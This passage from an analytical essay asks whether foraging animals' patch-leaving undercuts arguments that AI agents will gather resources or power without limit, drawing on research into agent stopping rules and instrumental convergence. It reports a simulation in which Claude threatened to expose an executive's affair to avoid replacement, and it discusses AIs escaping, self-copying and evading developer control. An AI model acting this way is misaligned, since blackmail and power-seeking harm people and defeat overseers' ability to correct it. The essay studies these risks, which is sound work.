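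The models often did well for tens of steps and then drifted into adding too much. When they had two levels to manage, they sometimes pursued one and neglected the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to runaway maximization, but they acknowledge that the models may have been partly repeating and extending their own earlier actions. A model that copies its last move may overshoot without placing any value on having more. The experiment also can't show how often current agents take more access, computing power or other resources than a real task needs.

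### A price for continuing

Some designers have begun to account for the drawbacks of continuing when they build an agent's stopping rule. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that use tools such as search engines and databases. One program ranks the available tools by how useful they seem for a task. A second program, the stopping layer, works down the list and sets how many the agent will get. An extra tool may help, but it can also add expense and delay and expose more private data.

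The simplest form of their rule is to continue only if

added value / added cost ≥ λ

Here the designer sets λ, the least value that one more unit of cost must add. Suppose completing a task is worth 1 and five tools, in order of rank, have the values and costs below. The payoff after each tool is the total value so far minus λ times the total cost so far.

| Tool | Added value | Added cost | Added value / added cost | Payoff if λ = 0.05 | Payoff if λ = 0.20 |
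|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

At a price of 0.05, the agent should get four tools, because the fifth would add only 0.03 per unit of cost. At 0.20, it should get only two. In both cases, following the stopping rule gives the highest payoff.

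Unlike the theorem's forager, the agent stops acquiring tools altogether and gets on with the task. Offering it fifty more tools like the fifth would make no difference at either value of λ. The designer fixes λ, whereas the forager's threshold changes with its habitat. If λ were zero, the agent would take every tool that helped at all.

However, the designer has fixed the price of each tool, not the number the agent takes. If that price were halved to 0.05, the agent would take all five. Likewise, the stopping point under Brown's rule can disappear when the costs of foraging fall. The agent also stops only for the current task, and it starts acquiring tools again when it gets a new task.

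An agent that looks only one tool ahead can stop too soon. Suppose completing a task is worth 1 and requires two tools, each of which reduces the payoff by 0.20. The first tool is useless without the second, so the agent stops before taking it and gets a payoff of zero. Taking both would give 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Feng and colleagues therefore train their stopping layer to compare the payoff from stopping now with the best payoff it could reach by continuing down the list of tools.

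### How well agents learn to stop

The stopping layer learned from past tasks where the researchers knew which tools were necessary. In 67 customer-service tasks for a shop, with λ at 0.12 and equal costs, its average payoff was 0.400. Giving every task the same number of tools would have averaged at most 0.300, and choosing the best stopping point every time would have averaged 0.513.

It did less well in some other settings. In 114 telecom tasks with unequal costs, its average payoff was about zero, the same as an agent gets by taking no tools and failing. Perfect stopping would have earned 0.154. In 28 airline tasks, a simple threshold on each tool's score per unit of cost did slightly better than the learned stop, but 28 tasks are too few to be sure.

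Feng and colleagues also ran the shop tasks with a working agent. It completed 67% of the tasks when the learned stop gave it an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools, and 58% when it had all seven, but the difference may be due to chance. The separate layer chose the tools before the agent began, so the language model itself didn't learn to stop. The experiment shows that a designer can impose a useful limit, but not that the agent would keep to one on its own.

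Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, put a price on reasoning. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often continue after they could already have answered correctly. The researchers added a small network that decides after each paragraph whether the model should stop and answer. They trained it to maximize

accuracy − λ × length

where length is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model has written. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. If λ is 0.0001, they have to raise it by 10 points.

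This differs from stopping once the model is confident enough, which is closer to satisficing. Suppose two unfinished chains of reasoning each have a 10% chance of giving the right answer if the model stops now, but one is a few lines from the solution and the other is making no progress. A confidence threshold treats them alike, but a model that is penalized for each token should continue the first and abandon the second. Ehab and colleagues prove that, in some cases, even the best fixed threshold earns only a tiny fraction of the best stopping policy's reward.

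In tests with the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the learned stop cut reasoning by 59% on grade-school arithmetic and by more than half on medium-difficulty competition problems, but by only 7% on very hard ones. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the easiest and hardest sets and rose slightly on the middle one. The network had evidently learned to allow more reasoning where it was useful.

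It was less successful with DRPO-7B, a model that other researchers had already trained to reason briefly. On the hardest problems, the setting with the best overall trade-off cut reasoning by 54%, but accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. When Ehab and colleagues started training with a low penalty for continuing, the network often got stuck in a policy of almost never stopping, so they had to start with a higher penalty and lower it gradually.

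The stop also depended on enforcement. In the main tests, the researchers made each model give its final answer as soon as the network stopped its reasoning. When they let the models write freely after the stop, GPT-OSS-20B just answered. But if the stop had come very early, the other two often went on reasoning in the answer section, where the stopping network no longer applied. Ehab and colleagues attribute this to the two models' poor ability to follow instructions.

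## Whether patch leaving counts against open-ended resource gathering

The tool-using agent of Feng and colleagues stops acquiring tools because its designers penalize it for each one. Writers who believe in instrumental convergence worry about agents without such a penalty, which would usually have some reason to gather more. Animals look like a counterexample because they leave food behind even though nobody set a penalty for gathering it.

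The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in 2012. Some means, in Bostrom's view, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resources are one example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this statement into two claims and adds a stronger one. Applied to resources, the three claims are:

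- Goal Realization: resources would help agents achieve their goals, for many goals and in many situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue resources.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue resources so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

The case for expecting a catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to establish it.

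Foraging animals clearly fit Goal Realization, since the crumbs a starling leaves in the feeder would still have fed it. If foraging counts against the thesis at all, it must be because animals sometimes don't pursue what would be useful to them, or pursue it only to a limited extent.

### An argument from foragers

Neither Bostrom nor Thorstad discusses patch leaving, so the following argument is a reconstruction of how it might count against the thesis:

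1. Foraging animals are capable optimizers.
2. Foraging animals stop gathering at some margin, with more food still in reach.
3. So a capable optimizer can stop gathering at a margin.
4. So being a capable optimizer does not imply gathering without limit.

A single genuine example of an optimizer that limits its gathering would prove that optimizing doesn't always lead to unlimited gathering. It wouldn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what many agents are likely to do.

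The tests on starlings, rats and pigeons are fairly good evidence that foragers optimize well within a narrow range of problems. But an animal can do well by following a simple leaving rule, without comparing plans, and it may have no way to find a better rule when that one works badly. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, is about agents that work out what would help them and then do it.

People are a better test, and some of them forage for a living. But people were also capable enough to replace foraging with farming across most of the world, and farming yields far more food from the same land. So the foragers most like the agents Bostrom worries about are the ones whose total gathering has grown the most.

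### Leaving one source for another

The claim that foragers stop gathering is much weaker if it rests only on patch leaving. In the original habitat of 100-unit patches and five-minute journeys, the best forager leaves 42 units behind in every patch to gather more overall.

A well-known model of resource seeking in AI has a similar feature. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes this model, in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagine a universe made up of separate regions. Their agent cares about the state of each region and decides at every step how to divide its resources among them. It prefers to drain a region whenever the resources would bring it more value elsewhere, and it doesn't mind draining a region that it is indifferent to. An observer in a region where the agent had stopped spending resources might think it had lost interest in resources,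 when it had found a better use for them elsewhere.

This agent can act in every region at once, whereas a forager has to leave one patch to feed in another. The theorem's forager leaves food behind only to save time for other patches. If the forager could put a copy of itself in every patch, and each copy used 1 unit of food a minute, each copy would do best to stay until its marginal rate fell to that level. This would take 23 minutes, and by then the copy would have taken 90% of the food. If a copy used only 0.1 units a minute, it would do best to stay for 46 minutes and take 99%, compared with 58% for the single forager. Software is easy to copy, so an artificial agent might leave much less behind than an animal would.

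### Stopping altogether

A defender of the argument can reply that animals sometimes stop foraging altogether. Dominant pronghorn males cut their feeding short to guard females, and Kotler's gerbils spent less time foraging when they had extra seeds. Brown's quitting rule explains both cases. These animals weren't moving on to another source of food, so their behavior is much better evidence than patch leaving that foragers stop at a margin.

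But this reply depends on the animals' reasons for stopping, and an artificial agent may not share them. Food is worth less to an animal with a full stomach, foraging exposes it to predators, and some activities conflict with feeding. A pronghorn, for example, can't graze and chase off rivals at the same time. If an agent earns the same reward for every unit of a resource, the next unit is always worth as much to it as the last. An agent with backup copies may risk little by gathering more, and one with many copies could gather resources while doing everything else it values.

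An artificial agent may also have some of these reasons to stop. It uses electricity and time, people may shut it down if it takes too much, and its goals may conflict. But skill at optimizing doesn't by itself give an agent such reasons. So the argument's conclusion is true, but we can infer little about AI from it. Gerbils stop because of what they need and what they risk, and we would need to know the same things about an AI to predict whether it would stop.

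### Cheaper journeys and growing populations

Even a forager that leaves food behind may use more patches as foraging gets easier. In the original habitat, the best forager visits about six patches a day if each journey takes an hour, and about 92 if each journey takes a minute. With the shorter journeys, it takes less from each patch but disturbs about 16 times as many.

Lower costs also make poorer patches worth using. Suppose a patch holds 60 units of food, yields 6 units a minute at first and runs down in the same pattern as the others. An animal whose metabolic, predation and missed opportunity costs total 7 units a minute should stay out of it. If greater skill or safety cut those costs to 3, the animal should go in, feed for about seven minutes and take half the food. An agent that kept improving its tools could keep moving into poorer patches in this way, even though it left something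 behind in each one.

A limit on how much each animal gathers also doesn't limit how much the population gathers. Animals turn surplus food into offspring, which then need food of their own. Suppose that 10 foragers each collect exactly 500 units a day, enough for themselves and their young, and that their numbers grow by 10% a year. After 50 years there will be about 1,170 of them, still collecting 500 units each, but together collecting about 587,000 units a day instead of 5,000. Growth will end when food runs short, because of the habitat's limits rather than the foragers' restraint. The total gathered by AI agents with small, bounded tasks could grow in the same way if the agents copied themselves or if people kept starting more of them.

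### People and animals as evidence about AI

Writers on AI have found reassurance as well as warnings in human behavior. Thorstad points out that most people want money, that far fewer would rob a bank to get it, and that hardly anyone seeks to control the world. People hold back partly because they fear failure, but also because they care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others, and most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. This is better evidence against open-ended resource gathering than patch leaving is, because people understand what money and power could do for them and still limit what they will do to get them.

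An AI might lack these scruples, but Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent one would lack them badly enough to disempower humanity. Language models already show a good understanding of morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests the model could recognize the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the power to act and much to gain.

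The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answers this kind of reassurance in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. If 99 agents each stop at 1,000 units and one continues to a million, that one ends up with 91% of the total. Thorstad is testing a claim about a wide range of agents, but a single agent might be enough for the outcome Yudkowsky fears.

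Yudkowsky adds that developers would replace an AI that was too easily satisfied. In his example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers surely want AI that keeps working, but a company would also count its AI as a failure if it took the company's money. Commercial pressure therefore favours agents that do a lot for their users, and such agents need not gather a lot for themselves.

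In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that evolved creatures are a poor guide to machines. Natural selection gave animals goals that persist from one situation to the next, and staying alive serves nearly all of them. A chess program's goal covers only the current game, and no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to win. He thinks developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and that new instructions can always change.

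If, as Boudry argues, evolved drives are a poor guide to machines, then evolved limits are too. Gerbils are wary of owls because less wary gerbils were more likely to be eaten. A machine without that history has no more reason to share a gerbil's caution than its hunger. The argument therefore weakens both the fear and the reassurance that people might draw from animals.

Boudry makes an exception for AI systems that compete to survive and reproduce, or that escape and copy themselves. Such systems would probably come to resist being switched off. Animals would then be a better guide to how AI behaves, but how their populations grow might be more relevant than when each animal stops eating.

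The essay is more persuasive about how people should design AI than about what training produces. Boudry discusses a simulation in which the model Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. He thinks the model was only continuing a heavily staged story, but accepts that such role-play is reason enough not to give today's agents free access to email and bank accounts.

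### Whether seeking resources is worth it

Something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help with many goals, but that Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise have no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. The same consideration, opportunity cost, explains why a forager leaves a patch.

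One reply is that a superintelligent agent could get resources at much lower cost than people can. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. This objection is only partly right. An agent's desires determine how much it minds spending an hour, but the cost of a job also depends on how many hours it takes, and a more skilled agent needs fewer.

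Gallow then tests the thesis formally by imagining an agent with random desires. The expected strength of its desire is the same for every possible outcome, and how much it likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In a one-off choice, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With more options or more steps, Gallow finds that the agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires or lead to more choices later, but has no general tendency to gather resources.

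A tendency towards more choices can make an agent less likely to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent that picks a complete plan in advance will probably start by playing roulette, because most of the available plans begin that way.

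The result about pairs of options weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because gathering resources is a first step that many different plans share. Suppose an agent can either immediately bring about one of two outcomes, or gather resources first and then bring about one of ten others. If we pick one outcome from each group, each is equally likely to be the better one. But the best of all 12 outcomes is among the ten 83% of the time, so the agent will usually want to gather resources first.

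Gallow accepts the tendency towards more choices but denies that it amounts to a tendency towards resources. The roulette example illustrates that in some situations it doesn't. But money, energy and computing power often increase what an agent can bring about, and in those situations the two tendencies will largely coincide.

Gallow's point about costs survives this objection. Suppose the agent's liking for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and gathering resources uses up some of that value:

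| Cost of gathering first | Chance that gathering first is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 17% |

The agent chooses perfectly in every row of the table, so its skill doesn't determine whether it will gather resources. The table also doesn't predict how any real AI will behave, since a real AI gets its goals from training and probably values similar outcomes to a similar degree.

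*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Gallow and Thorstad with a partial defence of the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first option offers everything the second does and something more. Tarsney concedes that real options seldom compare this neatly, because most choices involve giving something up.

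In such cases, the kind of power an agent wants depends on how many outcomes would satisfy it. If there are four possible outcomes, the agent might be able to either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at one in six each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should rule that one out, because this guarantees a good result, while the other option gives only an 83% chance. An agent that is happy with just one outcome should raise the chance of that one, because this gives it a 50% chance of a good result instead of 33%.

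Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they could expect a very good result without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. Animals stop foraging for much the same reasons. A well-fed gerbil already has most of what it needs, and a gerbil near an owl risks being killed if it keeps foraging. In a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little.

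### What a task would need to have a stopping point

An agent has reason to stop gathering when

value of the next unit < cost of getting it + value of the best alternative

This generalizes Brown's quitting rule. If every unit is worth the same, takes the same effort and risk to gather, and takes nothing away from other activities, an agent that has reason to gather one unit has reason to gather every unit. It therefore has reason to stop only if some feature of the task eventually makes another unit not worth gathering.

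One possibility is that value levels off, as it does for an animal that is getting full. According to a discussion of Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI, an agent can value each extra unit less than the one before and still maximize its expected utility, the average value it can expect from its choices. An agent that has had enough can therefore optimize just as well as one that never has enough.

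Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a similar idea to AI systems that want things their developers never intended. It compares these wants to human hunger, which is compatible with being a good person and is now fairly cheap to satisfy. But almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat would probably do it. Developers should therefore meet any of an AI's wants that take few resources to satisfy, so that the AI doesn't have to get around their control to meet them. This should work only for wants that level off, and only while the supply continues.

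Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI's wants would all level off. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that people soon have enough oxygen but may never run out of ways to improve the world. They argue that if an AI has many preferences, one that never levels off is enough to make it want all the remaining resources.

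This follows if the AI gives up nothing to get resources and none of its other preferences count against taking them. Suppose an agent has met all its needs except one, which makes each further unit worth 0.01. It will gather without limit if it always gives up 0.005 in value to get a unit, and it won't gather at all if it gives up 0.02. Moral scruples can count against gathering in the same way. A person who never runs out of good uses for money may still refuse to rob a bank.

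An agent whose wants never level off can therefore still stop, provided that gathering more continues to take enough time or energy, or to carry a large enough penalty. Agents tend to need less time and energy as they become more skilled. A penalty that the designer builds into the reward, as in the stopping rules for tools and reasoning, doesn't shrink with skill. But it limits the agent only if the designer has applied it to every kind of resource the agent might take.

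The remaining possible reason to stop gathering is having something else worth doing. A starling doesn't feed while it sings, and singing uses little food. An alternative activity gives an AI a reason to stop only if the AI can't do it while gathering and the activity doesn't itself need ever more resources. Handing over the finished work and shutting down would qualify if the AI valued doing so, but running ever larger experiments would not, because they would keep needing more resources.

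### The value of being more certain

An agent may keep gathering resources even when its task has a fixed target and value seems to level off once the target is reached, because it can rarely be certain that it has succeeded. A comment on Forethought's proposal describes AI systems that finish their task and then use up the world's resources to make sure they haven't measured it wrongly.

Whether they would do this depends on how much certainty the extra resources add and what must be given up to get them. Suppose an agent's task is to have 500 units of food in store at the end of the day. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and surplus food has no value in itself. If the agent gathers exactly 500 units, there is a 10% chance that it will fall short because some food spoils or it has miscounted.

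Suppose first that every extra 100 units halve the chance of failure, and that gathering them lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01. The first 100 cut the risk from 10% to 5%, which is worth 0.05. The next 100 are worth 0.025, and the 100 after that 0.0125. A fourth 100 would be worth only about 0.006, less than the 0.01 lost in gathering them, so the agent stops at 800 units with a 1.25% risk of failure.

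In other tasks, certainty may be harder to buy. The last column of this table assumes that the agent has to double its whole store to halve the risk:

| Cost of each extra 100 units | Total gathered if every 100 units halve the risk | Total gathered if doubling the store halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 | 700 |
| 0.001 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 0.0001 | 1,400 | 7,100 |
| 0.00000001 | 2,800 | About 707,000 |
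| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

If gathering extra food takes no effort, the agent never has a reason to stop, even though it needs only 500 units. When a little extra food makes the agent much more certain that it has enough, even a tiny effort per unit keeps the total modest. If greater certainty takes a lot of extra food, the agent still stops, but when gathering takes very little effort it may first collect more than a thousand times what it needs.

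A designer could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 99% sure of success, which is a form of satisficing. It would then stop at 900 units in the easier case and 5,000 in the harder one, even if gathering more food had no drawback. The instruction must include stopping, because an agent told only to be at least 99% sure would meet that requirement equally well with a million units in store. That agent would stop only if gathering more had some drawback or it had a better use for its time.
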